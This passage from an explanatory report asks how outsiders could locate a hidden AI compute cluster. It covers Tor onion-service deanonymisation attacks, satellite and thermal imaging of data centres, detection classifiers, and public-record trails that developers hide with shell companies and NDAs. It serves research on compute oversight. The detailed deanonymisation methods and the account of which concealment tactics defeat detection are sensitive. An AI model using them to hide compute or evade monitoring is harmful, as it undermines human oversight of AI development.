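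Murdoch also suggested that temperature could reveal a server's location without a list of candidate servers. The searcher would read the server's clock through Tor to follow the daily rise and fall in temperature. The time of the daily peak would give the longitude, and the change in day length over several months would give the latitude. He did not test this. A ten-minute error in the time of the peak would shift the estimate by 2.5 degrees of longitude, about 280 km at the equator. Air conditioning, which data centres use heavily, would also distort the pattern. Murdoch proposed inferring the outside temperature from how often the cooling switched on.

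Zander and Murdoch (2008), in *An Improved Clock-skew Measurement Technique for Revealing Hidden Services*, showed how to read the server's clock through Tor. The timestamps Murdoch used in his first tests do not pass through the network, but a web server also puts the time, in whole seconds, on each page it sends. A reading at a random moment can be off by almost a second, which hides the effect of temperature. Zander and Murdoch adjusted the timing of their requests until the requests arrived just as the server's clock ticked to the next second, when the error is smallest.

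They used this to compare an onion service with 19 candidates, relying on natural changes in temperature instead of heating the server. The correct machine became the best match after 139 minutes, compared with 287 with random timing, although one wrong candidate remained a close match. They too used a private network, because delays on public Tor varied too much and onion services there kept disappearing after a few hours. Tor has become much faster since, but neither paper shows the method finding a server on the public network.

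### The Silk Road server

Silk Road was an online drug market that Ross Ulbricht ran as an onion service until October 2013. *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (Tarbell, 2014), a sworn statement by the agent who led the work, gives the FBI's account of how it found the server. In early June 2013, Tarbell and a colleague typed entries into the site's login page and examined the data that came back. Some of it contained an IP address that belonged to no known Tor relay. Tarbell entered the address in an ordinary browser and saw Silk Road's CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that users had to type to log in. He concluded that Ulbricht had misconfigured the page.

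The address led to a data centre in Iceland. On 12 June the United States asked the Icelandic authorities for help, and the Reykjavik police found heavy Tor traffic flowing to the server. They obtained a court order and secretly copied its contents on 23 July. The server's code contained the address of a backup server, which contained the address of another. Police arrested Ulbricht on 1 October. A slower response could have come too late. An earlier request about a different server in the same data centre took almost three months to produce traffic records, and by then that server no longer seemed to host a website.

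Several experts did not believe Tarbell's account of the login page. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, studied files from the seized server for Krebs on Security (2014). The server's settings, last changed on 6 June, allowed only one other machine, a front-end server, to fetch Silk Road's pages. An agent connecting directly after that date would not have received the CAPTCHA. Its logs showed that the FBI had instead received a page from phpMyAdmin, a tool for managing databases.

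Cubrilovic raised a more basic objection in *Analyzing the FBI's Explanation of How They Located Silk Road*. An onion service's data reaches visitors through Tor, so its source address is always that of a relay. Cubrilovic built an onion service, misconfigured it in various ways and saw only relay addresses. He thinks the agents more likely found or exploited a bug that made the login page print the server's settings, including its IP address. Reddit users had reported such leaks on 27 March and 3 May 2013. Tarbell's statement quotes a log in which Ulbricht recorded leaks on 25 March and 3 May.

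Security researcher Robert Graham suggests on his blog, Errata Security (2014), that investigators used "parallel construction", inventing a second route to their evidence to conceal the first. He adds that the logs do not disprove Tarbell's account. The public evidence favours Cubrilovic's explanation because it fits both the known leaks and the agents' odd attention to the login page. In both Cubrilovic's and Tarbell's accounts, the fault was in Ulbricht's website and Tor worked as designed.

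### The German timing analysis

In September 2024 the German public broadcaster ARD reported that police had identified Tor users by monitoring the network. According to Paganini (2024), in *Tor Project responded to claims that law enforcement can de-anonymize Tor users*, ARD's reporters found documents describing four successful timing analyses. The authorities had run their own Tor servers for months and analysed the data statistically.

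The Tor Project, which maintains the software, replied in *Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024). It believes that the police fully identified one user of Ricochet, a chat program in which every user's computer acts as an onion service. In its account, the police made the target's computer build circuits until one passed through a police relay next to the computer's guard. They then used records of who had connected to that guard, and when, to find the user. There were few candidates to compare because few people were using the guard and anyone with the Ricochet address could see when the target was online.

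The second stage may be harder against a server in a data centre, because the server is always online and so reveals less through when it connects and disconnects.

isabela and pavel point out that the attacks took place between 2019 and 2021 and that the target's outdated version of Ricochet lacked Vanguards. Ricochet-Refresh, the program's maintained successor, added the protection in June 2022. Tor has also removed thousands of suspicious relays since the attacks. But the Tor Project had not seen the documents, which the reporters showed only to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that supported their conclusions. In October 2024 the Tor Project added that it could not confirm whether another affected service had used Vanguards, though it thought this unlikely. The case is good evidence that police could defeat Tor's older design, and weak evidence about the current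 one.

### New attacks in 2026

Vanguards make a server's routes change slowly, which keeps hostile relays away from it but gives an observer more time to study each route. Constantinides and Rahimi (2026) exploit this in *The Cost of Stability*. Ordinary circuits last about ten minutes, but the circuit from a server to its introduction point lasts 18 to 24 hours.

One attack starts at the introduction point, whose address is public. The searcher contacts the service, which takes about a second, and records every address the introduction point sends data to during that time. The next relay towards the server must be among them. The searcher repeats this and keeps only the addresses that appear every time. When only one is left, the searcher watches that relay in the same way, and reaches the server after four rounds.

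Constantinides and Rahimi ran the attack nine times on the public Tor network against their own onion service, which used the default Vanguards-Lite. They found the server every time, after a median of 260 contacts. They express the total time as

total time = 31 seconds × number of contacts + 4 × time to gain a view of one relay

For 260 contacts, the first term is 2.2 hours. The second was zero in the experiment because the researchers owned all four relays and had forced the circuit to pass through them. A real searcher would have to get access to four relays that belong to other people, probably in several countries, and could spend at most 3.9 hours on each to finish within 18 hours. Iceland took weeks to act on the FBI's requests, so police using ordinary legal channels would run out of time. Allied intelligence services might be fast enough. Constantinides and Vassiliou, who published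 an earlier version of the attack, note that much of Tor's capacity is in the Fourteen Eyes countries, which share intelligence.

Under the proposed fix, the server rebuilds the hidden part of this circuit about every ten minutes while keeping the same introduction point. Constantinides and Rahimi assume, but have not shown, that ten minutes is too short for the attack.

In *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) run no relays and instead use records that internet providers already keep. Many providers' routers count one packet of data in every thousand and report a total for each address once a minute. Lee and colleagues downloaded a large file from their own onion service for a minute, paused for a minute and repeated this for an hour. They then looked for the same pattern in the records of 12,041 candidates, nearly all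 drawn from real Tor traffic, and identified the right one in all 97 tests.

The 97 tests were overlapping hours from three long runs against one server, so they do not amount to 97 independent tests. Correlations with the right server ranged from 0.72 to 0.98, and the lowest was only slightly above the best wrong candidate's 0.68. With many more candidates, some wrong ones would probably score higher, although a longer test should help distinguish them from the right server.

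A second version of the attack works about as well by sending only connection requests, so the service does not need to offer any files. A third sends nothing and relies on floods of requests from strangers. During a flood, Tor can make visitors solve a puzzle before they connect to an onion service, and it publishes the puzzle's difficulty. Lee and colleagues matched changes in difficulty with the traffic records and identified all 55 test cases when the floods began at different times, and 53 when they coincided. This version works only if the service uses the puzzles and is under attack.

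The searcher needs records from the right provider. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, one of the largest international providers could see at least one direction of traffic for 95% of onion services on average. But the researchers had to assume that every network hosts exactly one service, because nobody knows where onion services are. Records for 30,000 addresses would take up only about half a gigabyte a day.

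### How often does Tor itself fail?

Silk Road was most likely found through a bug in its own website, and the German user through a weakness in Tor that newer software had reduced. Two cases are too few to show how common each kind of failure is, and public cases are a biased sample. Prosecutors may have to explain in court how they found a server, but intelligence services rarely do, and police have good reason to keep a working attack secret. The German analyses became public about three years after they ended, only because reporters obtained the documents. Known cases therefore probably understate how often Tor itself fails. Lee and colleagues mention operations by Germany, South Korea and the United States, some aimed at more than 400 onion services.

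Operators often make mistakes. Ulbricht's log records four apparent leaks in nine weeks, even though he was protecting a business that the FBI was trying to shut down. Payment records play no part in Tarbell's account of finding the server. The Icelandic subscriber records listed only a hosting company that had leased the machine from the data centre. To confirm that Ulbricht ran the site, the FBI compared when he was online at home with when its administrator was active, which required no flaw in Tor.

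Police can also go to the companies that own the machines, as they did in the Dutch cases described earlier. A single raid can expose many hidden sites, as the German raid on the CyberBunker did in 2019.

All the attacks on Tor described here require an onion service that strangers can contact or at least look up. A secret cluster for training AI models doesn't need to be accessible to strangers, so these attacks would not help a searcher find it. Its operator would still have to power and cool it, and Tor does not hide electricity use or heat.

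## What can satellites and heat images show?

The equipment that powers and cools a large data centre mostly stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it without the operator's consent. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell images that show objects half a metre across, for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images every few days. Each pixel in these covers 10 metres of ground, which is too coarse to show a cooling fan but fine enough to show cleared land and new buildings.

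### What stands around the building

The hall that holds the servers is a large building with a flat, pale roof, and could easily be mistaken for a warehouse. The difference is that it has machinery along its edges instead of lorries and loading bays. The table draws on the methods of Epoch AI and of Koopmanschap and Barten, and on *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group.

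| Equipment | How it looks from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Large blocks, each with a few very big fans | Air-cooled condensers look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with many small fans | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| Backup generators | Narrow boxes in evenly spaced rows, without fans | They resemble shipping containers |
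| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | Many sites have none and take their power from elsewhere |
| Substation | A grey yard of metal frames, boxes and cables | It may serve a neighbour, or stand inside a building, as many do in China |

No single item settles the matter. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, generators and a substation together.

Builders clear the land, lay the foundations, put up the steel frame and add the roof and walls before they install the cooling and the substation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A data centre therefore looks like any other big shed for much of the construction period. However, in early images, the bare foundations can show where the rows of racks will go, before the roof hides them.

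### From fans to chips

Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site can use, and then how much computing it can do. It fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relates a unit's capacity to its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. An analyst identifies the type of unit, counts the units and applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

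facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE is PUE calculated from maximum power instead of average use.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model predicts a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these details. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 US gallons a minute through the towers. The industry's usual conversion is 4.396 kW of cooling for every three gallons a minute, so the permit implies 211.7 MW. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

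Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the servers and network. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it assumes they are the type the owner was buying one quarter before the site opened. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025 has Nvidia B200s.

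Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* concludes that Buildings 1 and 2 of Meta's data centre in Eagle Mountain, Utah, are running, because many of the cooling fans have coloured smears and there are cars at the entrances. Many imaging satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan blade appears in a different place in each colour and leaves a smear, while a fan that is switched off does not. The cars are weaker evidence, since they could belong to construction workers. Epoch AI also used fan smears to judge that a building in Chester, Virginia, was operating.

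Epoch AI estimates Eagle Mountain's IT power at 133 MW. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest operators, so the whole site would need about 160 MW. An H100 and its share of the server use 1.27 kW, and Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the total to 1.45 kW per chip. At that rate, 133 MW would run about 92,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates 151,000 H100-equivalents, which implies chips that do about 65% more computing per watt than the H100. An analyst who got the power right but assumed H100s would therefore underestimate the site's computing by nearly 40%. Epoch AI also bases its cost estimate on power, at $38 billion per gigawatt, which comes to about $5 billion for 133 MW.

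The power estimate can be wrong because operators can run the same cooling unit at different settings. A unit's real capacity could be half or double what the model predicts, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that value, and it was almost exact in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on these reference values, so it may do worse on new sites. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

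Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Analysts can catch such mistakes by checking other evidence. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, including the cooling, the chips and direct reports of the site's power. These gave estimates of between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts.

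The cooling model does not work when a site has no external cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) named cooling equipment as a key reason why outsiders can discover large data centres. Yet the largest site Epoch AI now lists by power, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, has no external cooling equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch AI estimated the Indiana site's IT power at 1,037 MW from satellite images, official filings, press reports and the efficiency of Amazon's chips. It expects such designs to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack, but for now cooling equipment is an unreliable sign of even the largest data centres.

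### Checking what companies announce

Analysts can also use images to check what a company says about its progress. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna, which planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. On 3 May 2024 the site had two fenced construction yards and some storage units, and Khazna had not yet said it would build there. On 15 October Khazna announced that work had begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground inside it.

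Khazna's next claim, made on 21 April 2025, was that the "steel structures" were complete. This looks wrong, because an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and the metal frame was only nearing completion in late August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but its April announcement moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. The later date was more realistic, since builders were still installing the roof in November 2025.

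The study's second case was Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened in 2024. Analysts could see three substations beside it in a satellite image. The local utility had published an image with two of them marked, one at 8 MW and the other at a planned 150 MW. The third was about as big as the second, which suggested another 150 MW, and in May 2025 the utility confirmed that xAI had asked for that amount. The estimate depended on the utility's labels as well as the satellite image. Epoch AI's cooling estimates for the same site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, a wide range that includes the published figure of 300 MW.

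### Which turbines were running?

Colossus 1 also had gas turbines, which xAI had installed without air permits. Residents noticed them in the summer of 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity that opposed the turbines, commissioned a flight over the site and counted 35 of them in the photographs it obtained in April 2025, according to its timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 were running.

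A turbine looks much the same whether it is on or off, so an ordinary photograph could not settle that dispute. The centre sent up a second flight with a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light. The new images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). xAI later removed the turbines that had no permit. The county approved 15 turbines in July, and a satellite image from 19 October shows 12.

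In January 2026 the news organisation Floodlight used a thermal drone at the plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the plant's 27 unpermitted turbines were running. State regulators did not dispute that some were operating, but replied that the turbines needed no permit because they stood on trailers.

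*Inside the reporting*, by Gillies, recounts that reporter Evan Simon could see at once that several exhaust stacks were very hot, but he consulted three experts to interpret the images before Floodlight published a number. Emails between the company's consultants and the regulators confirmed how many turbines were on the site. Simon flew the drone from a neighbour's garden. Fences and trees blocked the neighbour's view of the plant, but anyone nearby could hear it.

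Both sets of images came from close range, one from a handheld camera in an aeroplane and the other from a drone. A searcher who cannot fly over a site needs a satellite that can take similar images from several hundred kilometres up.

### What thermal satellites add

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. A thermal sensor measures this radiation, so it also works at night, whereas an ordinary satellite camera depends on reflected sunlight.

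The main difficulty is the coarse resolution of public thermal sensors. Those on the US government's Landsat 8 and 9 satellites have pixels 100 metres wide, so each pixel records an average over 10,000 square metres. A chiller yard measuring 10 metres by 10 metres would fill 1% of a pixel. If the yard were 20 °C warmer than its surroundings, it would raise the pixel's average by only about 0.2 °C, which an analyst could easily mistake for ordinary variation between roofs and fields.

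The British company SatVu offers heat images with pixels 3.5 metres wide, so the same yard would fill about eight of them. Khazna's planned site in Ajman, at 100,000 square metres, would cover ten Landsat pixels and about 8,000 of SatVu's. At SatVu's resolution, an analyst may be able to tell individual cooling units or transformers apart. SatVu launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026.

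SatVu sells its images to investors who want to know when a data centre starts work. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says the company can often see a site start up days or weeks before the public announcement and pick out which substations and cooling units are active. This is plausible, given what cameras on aircraft have shown, but the article is marketing and illustrates the claim with one site instead of testing it against known opening dates. A thermal satellite cannot provide the round-the-clock, all-weather oversight that SatVu also promises, because thick cloud blocks infrared radiation and a satellite in low orbit sees any one place only briefly on each pass.

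The thermal image that SatVu (2025) released in December shows a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Chips that mine Bitcoin turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do, so a thermal image can show that machines are running but not what they are computing. It also cannot identify the tenant. Power use is hard to estimate from temperature, even roughly, because wind cools surfaces and cooling towers carry away much of the heat as water vapour.

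Thermal images might be most useful for buildings like Amazon's, which have no fans outside to count but still have to release their heat. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that warm roofs and walls could be visible at a resolution of 3.5 metres and proposes research into this.

### Can software do the searching?

People cannot inspect every large building in a country by eye, so researchers have tried to train software to recognise data centres. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW. It missed the only four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

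A perfect score means little without the number of large sites tested, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give. If a classifier misses a share *p* of large sites, the chance that it finds all of *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is reasonably consistent with a perfect score. That rate is 26% for 10 sites, 10% for 30, and 3% for 100.

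The evidence on small sites is thin too. A classifier that recognised half of them would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time. The largest site missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample contains none between that size and 10 MW. Clymer's result is consistent with a detection limit anywhere in that range, so 10 MW is a round number rather than a measured threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 10 MW, rests on this single analysis, and that more effort might find smaller sites.

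Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit near there. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW cluster fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and a row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW an operator would normally use air-cooled chillers, which are common on ordinary buildings, and at 100 kW the facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

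Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues ran a larger test with the free Sentinel images in *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026). They collected 18,756 images from around the world, each covering 600 by 600 metres, and trained several AI models to identify the kind of infrastructure in each. The best model scored 77.6% on data centres by F1, a measure that combines the share of real data centres a model finds with the share of its "data centre" labels that are right. If its two kinds of error were equally common, it would find about 78 of every 100 data centres, and about 22 of every 100 sites it labelled as data centres would be something else. Its score for transmission substations was only 39%, partly because different kinds of substation look almost identical at 10 metres per pixel. An automatic search for substations would therefore not help much at this resolution.

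The benchmark doesn't sort data centres by power, so it cannot confirm Clymer's result. It is also easier than a real search, because every picture is centred on a known piece of infrastructure. A searcher would also have to scan shopping centres, factories and warehouses, so even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem. Suppose 100 of a country's 100,000 large buildings are data centres. A program that finds all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 1,099 candidates, of which about one in eleven would be real. Analysts would still need to check the candidates, which they could do by buying sharper images.

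### Do satellites discover sites or confirm them?

Epoch AI mostly starts with company announcements, news, social media posts, other organisations' databases and its own earlier research, then uses satellite images to find a data centre's exact location and measure what is there. The headline of 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* may instead suggest people scanning images until they spot a secret building. In that article, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain gives estimating power, not finding sites, as the reason for the interest in cooling.

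The examples in Epoch AI's account of its method support this. Stargate Abilene was in an earlier Epoch AI database, and the data company Aterio had reported a site called Goodnight. *The New York Times* first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi. The researchers knew only that some were in Madison County, so they searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. But the researchers also found some sites in satellite images by chance. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of a Meta data centre, they came across new data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

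Epoch AI does not publish how many sites it found by each route, so it is unclear how often an image came first. In all of these examples, though, something other than an image had already led the researchers to the right area. When an image search fails, they look for documents, which often give a more precise address. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch and better for following construction at a known site.

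The approach has still covered many data centres. Epoch AI's catalogue began in November 2025 with 13 US sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. It had grown to 75 sites by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, and now has 96, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that the catalogue covered 46% of global capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

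Not all of the remainder is hidden. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024 and has only recently expanded beyond the United States. It also acknowledges that there are many data centres below 100 MW, and that some sites are so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them, in which case its researchers would not know which county to search.

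## What do public records, suppliers and staff give away?

To build a large site, a developer must ask other organisations for land, power, water and permission, and each request creates a record. In the United States, many of these records are public or become public on request.

### The paper trail of an ordinary project

The table follows a commercial project roughly in order, although developers often take several of the steps at once.

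| Step | Record | What a searcher may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Buying land | Deeds, parcel databases, company registrations | Acreage, the buyer's legal name and mailing address |
| Changing the permitted land use | Zoning applications, council minutes | Location, size and layout |
| Seeking tax breaks | Agreements with development agencies | Planned spending and jobs, sometimes the equipment |
| Connecting to the grid | Utility contracts, regulators' case files, grid operators' notices | Megawatts, and when the site needs them |
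| Securing water | Supply agreements | Expected consumption |
| Installing generators or turbines | Air permit applications | Number, type and output of the machines |
| Construction | Building permits | Blueprints, contractors, value of the work |
| Buying equipment | Customs records, suppliers' reports to investors | Type and quantity, delivery dates |
| Hiring | Job advertisements, staff profiles on networking sites | The town, the kind of work, the likely opening date |
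| Connecting to the internet | Address registrations, exchange-point directories | Which networks are present in which building |

The secret project in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, which turned out to be Meta's, left several of these records. In February 2025 the state's development agency agreed to exempt the developer from sales tax on its purchases. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, reported that the contract named the developer only as Degas LLC but described a data centre on around 800 acres and investment of about $837 million. A proposed electricity agreement with the utility Alliant Energy gave a better idea of the site's size. Newly unredacted parts of it put the maximum at 220 MW, according to WisBusiness' *New details revealed for Meta’s Beaver Dam data center*. At 1.53 kW per chip, that would run about 144,000 H100s, though Meta may install other chips.

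Public records sometimes give the chip count directly, so analysts don't have to calculate it. Documents submitted to Develop Fulton, a development authority in Georgia, listed 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s in an xAI cluster in Atlanta, according to a Globaia data file that cites Business Insider. xAI shares the building with other tenants, so an analyst could not have worked out xAI's share of the power by counting the building's cooling units.

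Air permits for backup generators are especially useful for finding data centres. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, went through hundreds of permit files to compile a list of more than 500 planned US data centres. In a Texas database, it found 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate site under the name Longhorn Data Center (*How we identified 500+ planned data centers*).

Generator permits can understate a site's size, though. Backup generators often match a site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the developer Vantage applied to run 45 diesel generators with a combined output of 87 MW, according to Wisconsin DNR's *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*. The project will cost $15 billion, which would pay for about 400 MW of computing equipment at Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt. The generator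 figure is therefore probably less than a quarter of the site's actual size.

A searcher also has to look in the right files. At least 38 Texas data centres have received minor air permits since 2024, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*. Regulators designed one such permit for operators with a few backup generators, yet Stargate's minor permits cover 62 generators and 10 turbines. Elsewhere, the local government may not put any permits online.

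### How developers keep their names out

Most of these records contain the applicant's name, so developers apply under other names, usually that of a limited liability company (LLC). States such as Delaware allow LLCs to register without naming their owners. In Arkansas, two Delaware LLCs with the same manager fronted for Google, and one filed the permit applications, according to Quartz (2026).

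Officials then discuss the project under a code name. In Hermantown, Minnesota, early planning documents for a campus of more than 200 acres called it "Project Loon", Route Fifty (2025) reports. Dull wording can also hide a project. Menomonie, Wisconsin, signed an NDA with Balloonist LLC, the shell company also active in Beaver Dam. Two months later, the city council voted to include data centres in the land-use definition of "warehousing". Wisconsin Watch's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals* (2026) dates that vote to April 2024, more than a year before the city announced the proposal.

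Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) stop officials from supplying the names missing from public records. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in most cases local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities that had or expected a data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*.

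Asking a town whether it has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) may not reveal whether one exists for a data centre project. Port Washington and Mount Pleasant both told Wisconsin Watch that they had no NDAs for their data centres, but reporters later learned through a records request that Wisconsin's development agency had signed NDAs for both projects. In Menomonie, the agency signed its NDA 23 months before the public announcement, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Use of NDAs for Wisconsin data centers wider than previously known* (2026).

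### The memo that named Amazon

In Tucson, Arizona, one page of county records identified the company behind "Project Blue", a proposed 290-acre campus. On 7 July 2025 Arizona Luminaria, a local news site, asked Pima County for emails and memos containing terms such as "Project Blue". The county released a 2023 project profile that named Amazon Web Services. County Administrator Jan Lesher later said staff should have blacked out the name.

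The county had promised in an NDA to keep Amazon's name secret for five years or until the project was finished, whichever came first. The NDA contained the name, and Arizona Luminaria (2025) obtained that document too through a records request.

The memo still gave the right site, but its information about the tenant was soon out of date. The city council rejected the project in August, and the developer switched from water to air cooling. Three sources then told the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon had pulled out because air cooling did not suit its operations, and that the developer was negotiating with Meta.

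### The Amazon Atlas

In 2018 WikiLeaks published the "Amazon Atlas", a 20-page list of data centres that Amazon's own staff had compiled. It dated from late 2015 and gave addresses and some operational details for sites in 15 cities and nine countries. DCD's counts for each area add up to 116 sites, 61 of them in the United States. Many entries also had contact names, phone numbers and email addresses, according to TechSpot's *Wikileaks dumps Amazon data center locations for all to see*.

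When Amazon rented space, a search for the building's owner would have turned up a landlord such as Equinix or CyrusOne. When Amazon ran its own sites, it often used less recognisable subsidiaries such as VaData, Inc. WikiLeaks' *Amazon Atlas* (2018) notes that outsiders could otherwise find traces of the sites mainly in government records, or when a storm or other failure took one offline.

WikiLeaks put the addresses on a public map and turned the document into a puzzle game to encourage people to research the sites. The list was already three years old and lacked Amazon's newer regions. Amazon still withholds individual locations for security reasons and to keep operational details from competitors.

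In December 2023 Amazon employees warned that the company's new chatbot, Q, was revealing data centre locations, according to internal documents described in Platformer's *Amazon’s Q has ‘severe hallucinations’ and leaks confidential data in public preview*. Amazon told TechHQ that Q had not leaked confidential information. The employees also complained that Q made things up, so an address it gave could have been false.

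A larger leak in 2025 shows how much outsiders had missed. Amazon used 924 data centres in more than 50 countries in 2023, according to SourceMaterial's *Amazon’s hidden data centres* (2025). Two commercial trackers had counted 449 and 364, or 49% and 39% of that number. In Germany, one public listing had four Amazon sites, while the leaked records had 50.

Most of the gap probably comes from rented space, because Amazon's agreements with its landlords are private. In early 2024 Amazon used more than 440 colocation facilities, which supplied only about a fifth of its computing power, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon data center tally tops 900 amid AI frenzy, documents show*. Some were a few racks in a shared building, while others filled most or all of a very large one. Public records are therefore much more useful for finding a campus that a company builds for itself than a hall it rents.

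### Talkative suppliers and careless staff

Suppliers often want the publicity their customers are avoiding. Michelle Ma, a Bloomberg reporter, says a company involved in one project tipped her team off to the deal. In GIJN's *Techniques for Investigating Data Centers*, she advises journalists to approach the smaller partners, including property firms, battery makers and lawyers. Some developers publish the details themselves. Crusoe gave the power capacity and number of chips at Stargate Abilene in its 2024 impact report.

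Workers can reveal a building's interior, which satellites cannot see. CTC Property, a company linked to xAI, accused a former subcontractor's technician of photographing the inside of a data centre it was building in Memphis. Some of the material ended up on Google Maps. In May 2026 a Texas judge ordered Google to remove it within 72 hours of CTC serving the order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Texas Court Orders Google to Remove Information Posted by User* (2026). The legal blog considers the order against Google "pretty clearly unconstitutional", because Google was not a party to the case. Even a valid order would not have removed any copies that people had already saved.

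Staff can also reveal a site without meaning to. Strava, an app that records runs and bicycle rides, released a world map of its users' activity. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian security student, noticed that it showed US military bases in war zones. Remote bases stood out because soldiers and aid workers were almost the only users nearby, whereas in American and European cities so many people used fitness trackers that individual routes were hard to pick out, as Fortune (2018) explains. Joggers' routes traced the internal layout of one large base that was missing from the satellite views on Google Maps and Apple's Maps, according to a Guardian report quoted in FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map*.

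Wired pointed out that many of the bases were already public knowledge. The greater danger may have been to individuals, since one researcher said he had used Strava data to follow a French soldier from a deployment abroad to his home. For a data centre, the risk depends on its surroundings. Technicians' lunchtime runs would hardly be noticeable on such a map in a suburban business park, but at an isolated site they could show up as a bright loop around the fence.

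### Joining harmless facts

A clue that fits hundreds of places can still be useful in combination with others. Suppose a searcher knows only that a company is building in one of 3,000 counties. A supplier mentions a new high-voltage connection, and one county in 10 has one. An unknown LLC has bought several hundred acres, which has happened in one county in 15. Someone is advertising for data centre technicians, as in one county in 20. If the clues are independent, the expected number of wrong counties that fit all three is

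3,000 × 1/10 × 1/15 × 1/20 = 1

The searcher now has about two counties to examine, the right one and one false match, and can buy satellite images of both. In practice more false matches would remain, because developers all look for land near power lines and the clues tend to occur together.

Documents that are harmless separately can reveal a hidden data centre when combined, which intelligence agencies call the mosaic effect. It is hard to prevent because a clerk who checks each document separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. The general problem is that each access can be permitted when the combination is not, and *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes it as unsolved.

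The news organisation Hunterbrook Media used the same approach in Piqua, Ohio, where city officials had signed an NDA with J5 LLC, the developer of a 600-acre project. The NDA did not affect the annual filing for J5's Nevada branch, which listed its address as a building at Meta's headquarters in California and named a former senior Facebook lawyer as manager. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* concludes that J5 appears to be a front for Meta, which did not respond to a request for comment.

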